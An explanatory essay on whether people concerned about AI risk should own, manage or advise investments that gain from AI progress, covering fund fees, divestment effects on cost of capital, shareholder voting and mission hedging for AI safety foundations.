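# Should people worried about AI risk manage or advise money that gains from AI progress?

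## The question and the background it needs

Some people who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe also own, manage or advise on investments that gain value when AI advances faster. They include savers with technology shares, hedge fund analysts, trustees of charitable endowments, and people who run funds based on a forecast of rapid AI progress. Whether they should do this, and on what terms, is a question in applied ethics. It draws on an older debate about taking a well-paid but morally questionable job in order to donate the pay, and on facts about who receives the money when an investor buys a share.

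The dilemma arises for someone who expects AI systems to improve quickly, and the companies that build and supply them to earn far more than their share prices now imply, but who also thinks slower capability growth (the increase in what AI systems can do, and in the computing power and money that drive it) would be safer. Slower growth would leave more time for AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction or loss of control. She therefore has a reason to buy AI shares, or to sell her forecasting skill to people who will, but also a reason to keep her money and labour out of the industry. The problem mostly goes away if she thinks AI shares are overpriced, since she then has no profit to forgo, or if she thinks fast growth is harmless, since she then has much less to feel uneasy about.

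Ordinary savers face this question with small sums. In the online discussion *Ethical AI investments?*, one saver described selling shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta after watching an interview about AI risk. The saver did not expect the sale to change the course of AI, but did not want to "invest in the end of humanity". Professional investors face the question with much larger sums. IBTimes UK reported in *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* that Situational Awareness LP, the AI-focused hedge fund of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and lost 65% in the third quarter. Gains on that scale could fund a great deal of safety work if they were donated before later losses erased them.

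### Four roles and their pay

A person can stand in at least four positions towards such money, and they carry very different amounts of control.

| Role | What the person decides | How the person earns |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | What to buy and sell, how to vote the shares, what to do with the gains | Keeps the whole gain and bears the whole loss |
| Fund manager | What the fund buys, how much it borrows, usually which investors it admits | A yearly fee on assets and a share of the profit |
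| Salaried analyst | What to recommend; someone more senior makes the trade | A salary, often with a bonus |
| Outside adviser | Which clients to accept and what to tell them; the client makes the trade | Fees by the hour, by the project or as a percentage of assets |

The principal is the person or institution that owns the money and decides how to use the profits. An owner is her own principal. Everyone else in the table works for a principal and has little or no say over how the principal uses the gains. Unlike most analysts, an outside adviser can turn down one client and keep the others.

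Fund managers control more than analysts do, but less than an outsider might suppose. According to the *Investor Bulletin* on hedge funds from the SEC, the US securities regulator, managers owe a fiduciary duty to the funds they run, which is a legal duty to act in the fund's interest. A manager probably cannot pass up a profitable trade just because they think it would speed up AI, unless the fund told its investors in advance to expect this. The investors are typically pension funds, insurance companies and wealthy individuals, and those who supply money without running the fund are called limited partners.

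A fund's fees determine both how much its manager could give away and how much might tempt her. According to the SEC, funds usually charge 1% to 2% of assets a year plus 20% of the profit. Suppose a $500 million fund charges 2% and 20%, and its investments rise by 40%, making a profit of $200 million. The management fee is $10 million, and the performance fee is $40 million if the fund calculates it on the whole profit. The manager's firm collects $50 million, out of which it pays its staff and other costs. The limited partners, whose plans the manager does not control, keep the other $150 million, or three quarters of the profit. Any donations she makes come out of the firm's quarter.

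If the fund also invests $500 million of borrowed money, which is called using leverage, the same 40% rise brings $400 million before interest, and the performance fee doubles to $80 million. A 40% fall would wipe out $400 million of the investors' $500 million, but the firm would still collect its $10 million. The SEC warns that performance fees could lead managers to take greater risks for this reason. A manager with her own savings in the fund would lose money too, which reduces the temptation to take those risks but doesn't remove it.

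An analyst's pay is smaller and steadier. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) put starting pay in some finance jobs at about $50,000, plus bonuses of up to 100%, and pay later in a career at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars a year. The figures are old, but a bonus still gives even a junior employee some stake in whether AI shares go up.

### Who receives the cash

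In a primary investment, an investor buys newly issued shares or debt, and the company receives the money. In a secondary investment, an investor buys existing shares from another investor, and the company receives nothing directly. People who argue about whether it is wrong to "invest in AI" often don't distinguish between the two.

The stock-market listing of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, included both. Anthropic (2026) reported that in November it sold about 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each, raising about $91.6 billion before the banks' commissions and other costs. That was primary investment. Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares in the same offering, worth nearly $2 billion, and Anthropic received none of that money. Those shares were only about 2% of the total, so a buyer in the offering was in effect funding the company.

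A week later, on 27 November, the shares closed at $91.88, according to IBTimes UK. An ordinary investor who bought one on the exchange that day paid its previous owner rather than the company. Such a purchase can still help a company a little by supporting its share price, though for most buyers the effect is tiny.

### How the work could do harm

The most direct way investment can speed up AI progress is by giving developers cash. Besides its public offering, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of new shares privately to seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bringing the total it raised to nearly $118 billion. It had also committed to more than $70 billion of computing purchases and leases over the following twelve months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Much of any new investment therefore probably goes to computing power, one of the main drivers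 of capability growth.

Endorsement can do harm even when no money is involved. If a well-known safety researcher backs an AI company, prospective employees may take this as a sign that decent people can work there. The Diff, a finance newsletter, describes how a company known as the most safety-conscious could attract talent more cheaply and then use it to build more capable models. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* that anyone who takes a doubtful job makes it more acceptable for others to follow, and that most of those followers will not donate their pay. It expects the effect to be largest when the choice is unusual and the person has a big network or a public platform, as would be true of a prominent AI safety figure who opens a fund. Such a choice could also harm the wider movement's reputation.

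Information is a third route. Research that an analyst writes for one client can influence many other investors, because they watch what successful funds buy. *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*, in The Straits Times, reports that investors studied Situational Awareness's quarterly filings for clues to the next big AI trade. If a fund correctly predicts that a shortage of memory chips or electricity will hold AI back, and others copy its purchases, capital may reach the bottleneck sooner, though how much sooner is very hard to estimate.

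Investment advice can also do harm through how the investor spends the profits. A generic institution, such as a pension fund, an endowment or a trading firm with no particular aim for AI, will spend its gains on pensions, scholarships or dividends. An accelerationist principal wants AI developed faster and spends money or influence to that end, so good advice increases its budget for something the adviser thinks is dangerous. This harm depends very little on which shares the adviser picked.

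Finally, the work may change the person who does it. Someone whose bonus, reputation and friendships all depend on rapid AI progress could come to find the arguments for slowing down less persuasive, perhaps without noticing. 80,000 Hours advises particular caution when people stand to gain influence, money or status from the harm they are trying to justify. If others rely on this person's judgement, for example because she also awards research grants or advises a government, her stake in AI progress becomes a conflict of interest, because it could bias her decisions or advice.

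### What the work could be good for

The obvious benefit is donations. MacAskill gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who can work as a doctor for a charity at $50,000 a year, or take a job at $150,000 and donate $100,000. She lives on $50,000 either way, but her donations could pay for two charity workers, one in her place and one more. She can also redirect her donations if she learns that another cause is more urgent, whereas a doctor who has spent ten years training for one kind of work cannot easily switch.

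Another attraction of gains from AI shares is their timing. The Diff suggests that some wealthy backers of the Situational Awareness fund may fear AI and want as much money as possible if AI moves too fast, so that they can spend it on reducing the danger. This is a form of mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain most when a charity's money is needed most. It works only if money can still reduce the danger at that point and the fund has not collapsed before then.

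Influence is harder to measure. A large shareholder can vote and usually get a meeting with management. An analyst might persuade a pension fund to treat weak safety practice as a financial risk, and an adviser might talk a client out of supporting something reckless. But people who take doubtful jobs for the sake of influence tend to be optimistic about how much they will have. 80,000 Hours explains this statistically. When an estimated benefit is exceptionally large, part of it is usually error, so a better estimate would be lower.

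The work also teaches people about the AI industry. Someone who forecasts chip demand for a living finds out quickly when she is wrong, and she may come to understand the industry better than a researcher who only reads about it. That could improve safety policy if she shares what she knows. But an investor's edge comes from knowing what others don't, so she has a reason to keep her best findings private until she has traded on them.

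### Counting effects, and what counting may leave out

All of these harms and benefits need comparing with what would have happened anyway. The difference is the counterfactual effect of a choice. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd 2012) applied this standard to jobs. The EA Forum's entry on it uses Todd's example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Her effect is smaller than 100 lives, because another surgeon would probably have taken the post and saved many of the same patients.

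Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same job or supplied the same money. In MacAskill's example, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week adds only one if her stand-in would have saved nine. Harms shrink in the same way, so an analyst whose replacement would have written much the same report adds little to capability growth by writing it. Investors can be replaceable too. Business Today reported that Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had first announced, which suggests that other buyers would have taken any shares one worried investor declined. The argument is weaker for a young company with few willing backers.

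Todd holds that a proper estimate has to follow a chain of displacement, in which the person who would have replaced the analyst takes another job, pushes out someone else there, and so on. 80,000 Hours had helped to spread the idea of replaceability, but in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) it called replaceability a relatively weak argument for taking a job in order to donate. It put more weight on the flexibility of donations and on the fact that some people are unusually good at earning money.

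Offsetting means doing good, for example by donating, to make up for harm one has contributed to. Some harms can be too large to offset. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre cites a Wall Street veteran, Allen, who said that to undo the damage they had caused, everyone in the mortgage securitisation business would have to give more than they had ever made.

Complicity is moral responsibility for helping or joining in a wrong that someone else commits. A person can be complicit even if their involvement made no difference to the outcome. For example, a getaway driver is still complicit if the gang had a second driver waiting. One participant in *Ethical AI investments?* argued that holding shares does almost nothing for a company, but still thought it wrong to choose to profit from actions that might destroy humanity, and admitted that counting consequences did not explain why.

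### Three open questions

An analyst could do the same work for the same pay for a pension fund or for an investor who wants to speed up AI development. If only consequences matter, whether the choice of client matters depends on what each would do with the profit and how much of it each would make without her. If complicity also matters in itself, the client's aims could rule out the job even when her contribution is small.

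Judging whether donations can make up for harm requires estimating the good and the harm in comparable terms, and neither is easy to measure. It also requires a view on whether helping some people can excuse putting others at risk. This second issue is less of a problem for donations to AI safety than for most offsets, because they are meant to protect the same people who bear the risk.

A related question is which rules should govern the work. Someone who decides each case as it comes up will usually have a financial stake in the answer, which is a reason to decide some things beforehand, such as which clients to refuse, whether to buy newly issued shares in AI developers, how much of the gain to give away, and what to disclose to the people who rely on their advice.

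## Owning shares in listed AI companies

A saver who buys $1 million of existing shares in a large chip or cloud company can speed up AI only by raising the share price, and selling the shares can slow AI only by lowering it. Economists have studied this effect for decades in research on divestment, which means selling or refusing to buy a company's shares because of what the company does. Most of their evidence comes from oil, coal, tobacco and similar industries, so applying it to AI requires some care.

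### One purchase, step by step

The saver's order pushes the price up slightly, because she has to offer enough to persuade someone to sell. A higher share price lowers the company's cost of capital, which is the yearly return investors require before they will finance it. If that return falls from 9% to 8.8%, a data centre expected to earn 8.9% becomes worth building. The company then invests a little more, some of the extra money buys AI chips, and more computing power probably brings better AI systems sooner.

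The table follows $1 million through these steps. The assumptions are round numbers for illustration, and several of them lean towards a large effect.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The saver buys $1 million of existing shares | The seller gets $1 million; the company gets nothing |
| Price | The company is worth $3 trillion, and each dollar of buying adds a dollar to its total market value | The price rises by one part in 3 million, or a hundredth of a cent on a $300 share |
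| Cost of capital | The company pays out 3% of its market value a year, its growth prospects stay the same, and the price rise is permanent | The required return falls by 0.0001 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point) |
| Investment | The company invests $100 billion a year, and would invest 10% more if its cost of capital fell by a full percentage point | It invests about $10,000 a year more |
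| AI progress | Half of the extra investment goes to AI | AI spending rises by about $5,000 a year |

The third step uses a standard formula, in which the return investors expect equals the yearly payout divided by the price, plus growth. The whole chain up to investment comes to

extra investment = purchase × price multiplier × payout yield × sensitivity × (yearly investment ÷ market value)

which here is $1 million × 1 × 0.03 × 10 × (100 ÷ 3,000), or $10,000.

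A high share price also lets a company pay staff or buy other businesses with fewer shares, a benefit the table doesn't include. If the same company gives its employees $20 billion of shares a year, a price rise of one part in 3 million saves it nearly $7,000.

Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than the year before. An extra $5,000 is one part in 145 million of that total. If AI progress rose in proportion to spending, each year that the saver held her shares would bring AI forward by about a fifth of a second.

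### How far the price moves

Selling shares can lower their price, because a share's worth to an investor depends on how many she already has. The more of one company she owns, the more its particular misfortunes can hurt her, so if the shares trade at $300, she will buy more only for less than that.

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001) modeled this in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, using a market where some investors refuse to hold polluters. Suppose 100 equally rich investors each own 1% of a company, and 20 of them sell. The other 80 must now hold 1.25% each. Each carries a quarter more of the company's own risk and wants a quarter more compensation for it, so the share price falls and raising capital becomes more expensive. If it becomes expensive enough, cleaning up is cheaper for the company than staying excluded. Using realistic figures in the model, Heinkel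 and colleagues found that green investors would need to control more than 20% of funds before any polluter reformed. They estimated the actual share at 10% at most.

A dollar's effect on prices also depends on whether it goes into one company's shares or the whole market. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimated that each dollar moved from bonds into shares raises the stock market's total value by about $5. Many funds have to keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares, so few of them sell when prices rise. One company's shares are much easier to replace with another's, and estimates for individual companies tend to be nearer $1, the figure in the table.

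A saver who swaps oil shares for AI shares brings no new money into the stock market, so the larger multiplier doesn't apply to her. It would apply if she moved money from bonds, but the $5 million would be spread over every listed company. A company that made up 5% of the market would gain about $250,000 of that, on top of the $1 million in the table.

The table's most generous assumption is that the price rise lasts. *Ethical AI investments?* includes the argument that a trade unconnected with a company's prospects moves its share price only briefly, because professional investors soon bring the price back. *Is impact investing impactful?*, on the EA Forum, estimates that prices probably recover fully within about six months of divestment. If the effect of buying fades as quickly, the saver's purchase adds about $2,500 to AI spending once, instead of $5,000 every year. The actual amount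 is probably lower, since companies don't plan data centres around a few months' share price.

The effect of even a large divestment campaign on share prices may fade. In the model in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* (Davies and Van Wesep, 2015), people who divest successfully earn lower and riskier returns than those who don't, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks, along with their influence on prices.

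### How much dearer capital becomes

The best-known estimate of how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital is very low. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) calculated it from the share of the market's money that socially conscious investors control, the proportion of companies they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest of the market. If the avoided shares rise and fall with the others, other investors will swap one for the other at almost the same price.

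In the United States, socially conscious investors held less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoided about a quarter of companies. Because the avoided shares moved very closely with the rest of the market, this raised the avoided companies' cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen calculated that such investors would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. A trade group that promotes this kind of investing counts far more money as socially conscious, but using its figure raises the estimate to only 8 basis points, Berk said in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*.

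Berk and van Binsbergen also checked the prediction against market data. The world's largest social index fund follows an index that adds or drops companies as their environmental and social ratings change. If divestment mattered, a company's shares should fall when the index drops it and rise when the index adds it. They found little effect on either prices or the cost of capital.

Other research finds a much larger gap in returns between respectable and disreputable companies. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) compared American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies with similar companies in other industries. Pension funds and other institutions sensitive to public opinion held fewer of the "sin" shares, and those shares earned higher returns, which means capital cost the companies more. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites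 a 2019 study in which a standard step down in a company's environmental and social ratings was associated with expected returns 13 basis points a month higher. That is roughly 1.6 percentage points a year, about 350 times Berk and van Binsbergen's figure.

Berk and van Binsbergen calculated the effect that divestment alone should have, while the studies of returns compare companies that differ in many ways. For example, investors may demand higher returns on tobacco shares because they fear lawsuits or new taxes, a possibility that Hong and Kacperczyk themselves raised. Such differences probably explain much of the gap between the two figures, though investors may also be more reluctant than the formula assumes to buy shares that others divest.

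The formula fits AI shares less well than polluters' shares. Berk and van Binsbergen's polluters are spread over many industries, so a large basket of their shares behaves much like the rest of the market. Companies that build AI or make its hardware tend to rise and fall together, and by one rough count they make up nearly 30% of the S&P 500. Investors who bought the divested AI shares would have less diversified portfolios, so they would want a lower price. AI divestment could therefore have several times the effect of ordinary divestment, but that would still be only a few basis points.

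Because of the same concentration, a saver with $1 million in an ordinary S&P 500 fund already owns close to $300,000 of these companies, even if she never chose to invest in AI.

### A small effect at a smaller cost

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued that people who dismiss divestment look only at its benefit. In *Analyzing divestment* (2019), he estimated that an investor could give up less than a dollar of her own welfare to cut a harmful company's output by more than five dollars. The size of the effect surprised some readers. Christiano said in an interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), that he had not expected it to be so large either.

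His argument starts from an investor who already holds the amount of a share that suits her best financially. Near that point, selling a little costs her almost nothing, because the last few shares were barely worth having. The yearly cost of moving away from her best holding is approximately

cost = ½ × risk aversion × (volatility)² × (change in holding)² × wealth

where volatility covers only the risk peculiar to that company, and the change is a fraction of her wealth. The effect on the company grows in proportion to what she sells, while her cost grows with the square of it.

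Suppose the saver has $10 million in total, including the $1 million of AI shares, and that risk aversion is 3 and volatility is 30% a year, both ordinary values in finance. Selling $100,000 of the shares costs her about $135 a year in lost diversification and, on the table's assumptions, cuts AI spending by $500 a year. Selling the full $1 million costs her $13,500 a year and cuts AI spending by $5,000 a year. AI spending therefore falls by almost $4 for each dollar she gives up if she sells $100,000, but by less than 40 cents per dollar if she sells all her AI shares.

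The price effect also depends on how much risk is specific to the company. If an investor sells shares that are nearly interchangeable with others, other investors undo almost all of the effect, but she loses almost nothing by selling. The ratio of benefit to cost stays the same. Christiano's claim about the cost of each unit of effect is therefore consistent with the total effect of 0.44 basis points that Berk and van Binsbergen measured. Christiano told Wiblin and Harris that the total is much smaller than campaigners often assume.

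This reasoning most strongly supports holding somewhat less AI stock than one would for purely financial reasons. Christiano went further and thought it might often make sense to sell all of it, or even to go short, which means borrowing shares and selling them to profit if the price falls. He was most hopeful about buying the better-behaved of two similar companies and shorting the other, because most of the risks they share then cancel out. An investor could do this with two chip or cloud companies that treat safety differently, if she could tell which was safer.

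Small practical costs can exceed the benefit of divesting. Christiano said he wouldn't want to pay even slightly higher fund fees to divest. An extra fee of 0.03% on the saver's $10 million would be $3,000 a year, over 20 times the cost of her first small sale. A foundation that holds AI shares as a mission hedge would lose more by selling than an ordinary saver would, because it would also give up the hedge.

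Critics have replied that if damaging a company were so cheap, businesses would short their competitors' shares to drive them out of the market. Another objection is that a good ratio has little effect when the amount is tiny, and that investors might do more good by earning as much as they can and donating it. In the example, the saver would have to judge whether cutting AI spending by $500 does more good than funding $135 of safety work.

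### Does one investor's effect round to zero?

A contributor to *Ethical AI investments?* estimated how much selling Microsoft shares would reduce the company's spending on AI. The estimate assumed that selling $300,000 of shares would lower the price by one cent for one month, which the contributor thought generous. Microsoft had about $60 billion of debt, and the estimate assumed that its interest rate would double from 2% to 4% if the share price fell from $300 to $100. Each cent off the price would then cost Microsoft about $60,000 a year in interest, or $5,000 for the month. AI made up perhaps a tenth of Microsoft's spending, so the sale would cut AI spending by about $500.

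That is about $1,700 for each $1 million of shares, not far below the table's figure of $2,500 if the price recovers in six months. Both calculations rest on guesses, so the agreement may be luck. The figure of a tenth is also too low now that AI takes so much of these companies' investment. But the contributor pointed out that Microsoft had been buying back more shares than it issued, and a lower price makes buybacks cheaper. According to the discussion, $1 million of shares can give the company at most $1 million, because otherwise the company would profit by buying its own shares until the advantage disappeared.

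Another participant objected that a small chance of making a difference can still matter if the difference is large enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that delaying advanced AI by a year would cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Delaying it by a fifth of a second would then cut the chance by about 7 in 100 billion. With 8 billion people alive, a saver would save an expected half a life for each year they don't hold the shares. On the Microsoft estimate, they would instead save about a fifth of a life, once.

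Half a life is too much harm to ignore. It is the harm done by $5,000 of AI spending, so the saver could offset it by giving $5,000 to safety work, if a dollar of safety work does as much good as a dollar of AI spending does harm. For a holding this size in a company this big, what she does with the gains almost certainly matters more than whether she owns the shares.

### How much the companies need investors

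*Ethical AI investments?* also argued that the largest technology companies are the least harmful AI investments, because they already have as much cash as they can usefully spend. This was more plausible in 2023 than it is in 2026. According to their 2025 accounts, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together took in somewhat under $600 billion of cash from their operations, and $725 billion of investment is well above that. Their income has grown since, but they also spend cash on dividends, buybacks and acquisitions. Meta alone sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025.

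But needing to borrow doesn't make these companies very sensitive to divestment. Even if the four borrowed the entire $725 billion, a rise of 0.44 basis points in their cost of capital would add only $32 million a year to their costs. The 8 basis points from the trade group's count would add $580 million. These are the effects that all socially conscious investors might have together, and one saver would account for a tiny fraction of them. A company with plenty of cash still has some reason to care about its share price, because it can use the cash to buy back shares instead of building a data centre, and a low price makes buybacks more attractive.

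The saver's money can have a larger effect on smaller companies that build data centres or supply them with power. In the formula above, the effect depends on a company's annual investment as a share of its market value, which was about 3% for the $3 trillion company. A data-centre company worth $5 billion might invest $2 billion a year, or 40%. With the other assumptions unchanged, the saver's $1 million raises its investment by about $120,000 a year, 12 times as much as for the $3 trillion company.

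Such companies also often raise more money from investors. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, raised about $1.5 billion in its stock-market listing in March 2025 and sold $2 billion of bonds at 9.25% interest two months later. If the $5 billion company sells $1 billion of new shares while the saver's purchase is holding the price up by 0.02%, it collects an extra $200,000. The effect on AI growth is larger if the company's data centres or power stations are the current bottleneck.

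A worried saver who wants a simple rule could avoid companies that invest heavily for their size and keep selling new shares or bonds, and worry less about the largest companies. She should also be wary of primary investment in AI developers, where her money goes straight to the company.

### When dearer capital makes a company behave worse

Even if divestment raises a company's financing costs, the company may not respond by doing less harm. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, measured how companies' environmental impact changed as their financing costs rose or fell. Companies that were already clean barely improved when their costs fell, but heavy polluters became considerably dirtier when theirs rose. This is probably because companies short of money keep using old equipment that earns cash now and put off cleaner investments that would pay back later.

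An AI company under financial pressure could make a similar choice. Safety testing delays products, and research into the risks of future systems may never earn anything, so managers might cut both before they cut spending on the next model. Davies and Van Wesep raise a related worry about executive pay. In their model, when a divestment campaign lowers the share price, the usual pay schemes reward executives for increasing harm.

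The comparison has limits, because a steel mill can keep polluting with its old furnaces, while an AI developer needs huge new investment to train a more powerful model. More expensive capital should therefore slow capability growth, even if it makes companies less careful. Which effect matters more depends on whether the danger comes mainly from fast progress or from carelessness at the leading companies.

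There is some evidence on the other side. One study found that companies cut their emissions faster after funds sold their shares to reduce the carbon in their portfolios. *Does divestment work?* reviews this study and accepts that such sales lower share prices, but questions whether they caused the emissions cuts and whether the study handled its data carefully enough.

### Selling or voting

Shareholders can also keep their shares and try to change the company, which economists call voice, rather than sell, which they call exit. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020) compared the two in a model and found that if most investors care even slightly about the harm companies do, voting leads to the best outcome for society. Exit does so only if everyone cares a great deal. If most investors are purely selfish, exit works better than voting, but usually neither achieves the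 best outcome.

For AI, much depends on what the majority of shareholders believe about the risk. Someone who owns shares across the whole economy has an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but she will vote for costly precautions only if she thinks one is reasonably likely. The people who most doubt that a catastrophe is likely may also be the keenest to hold AI shares.

Shareholder votes on AI so far have been about milder problems than extinction or loss of control. In December 2023, about 21% of the votes at Microsoft backed a request for a report on misinformation from generative AI. In February 2024, about 37% at Apple backed a proposal from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, asking the company to explain how it used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. Both proposals were advisory. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders hold special shares that carry most of the votes,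 so a proposal they oppose will fail even if nearly everyone else supports it.

Winning a contested vote is expensive. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2024) cites Engine No. 1, a small investment fund that spent $30 million to put three climate-friendly directors on the board of the oil company Exxon, though its stake was worth only $40 million. A saver with $1 million has one vote in 3 million at the company in the table. But filing a shareholder proposal is much cheaper than fighting for board seats. Under thresholds the SEC set in 2020, a shareholder could file one after owning $25,000 of shares for a year. In 2025, however, the regulator made it easier for companies to leave proposals off the ballot.

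Owners may influence a company even without a vote. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that companies cut their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds came to own more of them, with no sign of more shareholder proposals or more votes against directors. Kahn and his colleagues suggest that managers may try to please the owners they have, in which case divesting would remove a reason to behave well.

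Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found less influence from socially responsible investment funds. These funds chose companies that already polluted less and treated their staff better, but they did not significantly change how the companies behaved and rarely used shareholder proposals to try. One possible reason for the difference is that managers pay more attention to public pension funds, which are large and tend to hold shares for a long time. In either case, the effect depends on managers knowing what their shareholders want, and the managers of a $3 trillion company will not notice an investor who owns $1 million of it.

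A group of investors is more likely to succeed. Savers who each own $1 million could ask the funds that vote on their behalf to support the same proposal, such as one for a cloud company to publish the safety tests it requires before hosting a powerful model. They should disclose their financial interest in AI when they argue for caution. If they sell instead, their votes pass to new owners who, as Berk and van Binsbergen point out, will probably care less about the harm.

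## A charitable foundation that holds AI shares as a hedge

A foundation that pays for AI safety work has a reason to own AI shares that the saver in the last section lacks. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise when the foundation has more to do. If progress stalls, the foundation loses money, but it also needs that money less. The same reasoning applies to a cancer charity that owns tobacco shares, and people worked it out for cases like that before anyone applied it to AI.

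### Buying more of what the foundation opposes

Most foundations either divest from companies they disapprove of or keep a "firewall" between their investments and their charitable work, letting their money managers pursue the best return regardless of what the companies do. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) proposed that a foundation might instead buy more of an objectionable company's stock than an ordinary investor would, a strategy it called mission hedging.

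In her model, a foundation wants to reduce some harmful activity, such as smoking. It invests its endowment, and then an unexpected event changes both how much people smoke and the price of tobacco shares. Finally, the foundation spends everything it has on reducing smoking. Tobacco shares are a useful hedge only if a dollar does more good when people smoke more.

Roth Tran gives two reasons why a foundation's grants might do more good when the problem it works on is worse. First, some kinds of damage get worse as they accumulate. For example, destroying the last part of a species' habitat does far more harm than destroying the first. Second, some programmes solve a fixed proportion of a problem. An advertising campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps twice as many people if there are twice as many smokers. If neither reason applies, the foundation gains nothing from the hedge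 and should diversify like anyone else.

Roth Tran's full model also includes the shares' expected return, their exposure to the whole market, any donations the foundation would lose, any harm the purchase itself does, and the discomfort of owning the shares. Many foundations have few or no donations to lose, since 64% of American private foundations received none in 2011. Roth Tran thought that foundations' holdings were usually too small to change what companies do, which fits the evidence on listed shares in the previous section. She pointed out that foundation staff whose salaries depend on tobacco shares might fight smoking less hard, and recommended deciding case by case.

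Hauke Hillebrandt, who writes about philanthropy, extended the idea to AI and other causes in 2018. His example was a climate foundation with $1 million and two equally likely futures. Oil shares earn it $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if warming is severe, while a diversified fund earns $50,000 either way. He assumed that a dollar does ten times as much good under severe warming. On that assumption, the income from the oil shares does about 11% more good on average, although it is 30% smaller. With the same returns, the diversified fund would do more good if a dollar did less than four times as much good under severe warming.

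Hillebrandt suggested that donors worried about AI could buy shares in the technology companies that might bring about the danger sooner, then give the profits to safety work. He thought this would work best if AI became powerful over years rather than weeks. Jaan Tallinn, an AI safety donor and early investor in Anthropic, has made a related argument.

### An example with two futures

Suppose a foundation has $100 million, and fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. A broad fund grows to $110 million in both cases. AI shares grow to $170 million if progress is fast and shrink to $50 million if it is slow, so their average value is also $110 million. A dollar of safety spending does three times as much good in the fast case.

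Counting a dollar in the slow case as one unit of good, the foundation can expect the following from each investment:

broad fund: ½ × 3 × 110 + ½ × 1 × 110 = 220

AI shares: ½ × 3 × 170 + ½ × 1 × 50 = 280

AI shares come out far ahead, but this calculation assumes the foundation's last dollar does as much good as its first. On that assumption, the foundation should put everything into AI shares even if the ratio were 1.01 instead of 3. In practice, a foundation funds its best projects first, so each extra million does less good than the one before.

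A common way to allow for this is to value money by its logarithm, which means that doubling the budget always adds the same amount of good. Let *a* be the fraction of the endowment in AI shares and *k* the ratio between the value of money in the fast case and in the slow case, for the same total budget. The foundation has 110 + 60*a* if progress is fast and 110 − 60*a* if it is slow, so it wants the largest possible value of

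½ × *k* × log(110 + 60*a*) + ½ × log(110 − 60*a*)

Moving a little more money into AI shares adds good in the fast case in proportion to 60*k* ÷ (110 + 60*a*), and costs good in the slow case in proportion to 60 ÷ (110 − 60*a*). The best mix is where these are equal, which gives

*a* = (110 ÷ 60) × (*k* − 1) ÷ (*k* + 1)

The foundation should hold about 92% in AI shares if the ratio is 3, about 37% if it is 1.5, and none if it is 1. Above a ratio of about 3.4, the formula gives more than 100%, so a foundation that can't borrow would put everything into AI shares.

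At the best mix, the foundation's money in each future is proportional to the value of a dollar there. If a dollar is worth three times as much in the fast case as in the slow one, the foundation ends up with $165 million in the fast case and $55 million in the slow one.

The size of the benefit also depends heavily on the ratio. At a ratio of 3, the best mix is as good as having 14% more money in both futures. At 1.5, the gain is only 2%, and a foundation that put everything into AI would do as badly as if it had lost 5% of its money. A foundation that isn't sure the ratio is far above 1 therefore has little to gain from a large hedge.

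The foundation may also hold much of the hedge already. By the rough count in the previous section, companies that build AI or supply its hardware make up nearly 30% of the S&P 500, so a foundation invested in an S&P 500 index fund would reach 37% in AI shares by moving about a tenth of its money into them.

### Cheap shares and valuable dollars

People who worry about AI and own AI shares often give two reasons for owning them. They think the market underestimates AI, so the shares are cheap, and they think money for AI safety will do more good if AI progresses quickly. Only the second is a reason for mission hedging. A malaria charity would have as much reason to buy cheap shares, but no special reason to want more money when AI progresses quickly.

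In the example, AI shares are fairly priced if both futures are equally likely, because they then pay the same on average as the broad fund. If the foundation thinks fast progress has a 60% chance, it expects AI shares to pay $122 million on average and the fund to pay $110 million. Replacing *k* with *k* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of fast progress, includes this belief in the formula.

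| Chance of fast progress | Value of a dollar if fast, compared with slow | Best share in AI | Money if fast | Money if slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0% | $110 million | $110 million |
| 50% | 1.5 | 37% | $132 million | $88 million |
| 60% | 1 | 37% | $132 million | $88 million |
| 60% | 1.5 | 71% | $152 million | $68 million |
| 50% | 3 | 92% | $165 million | $55 million |

The foundations in the second and third rows hold the same portfolio for different reasons. The one in the third row is betting that it knows more than professional investors, so it should sell once share prices reflect what it believes. The one in the second row could think AI shares are fairly priced and still keep them for as long as safety funding would do more good if AI progress is fast than if it is slow.

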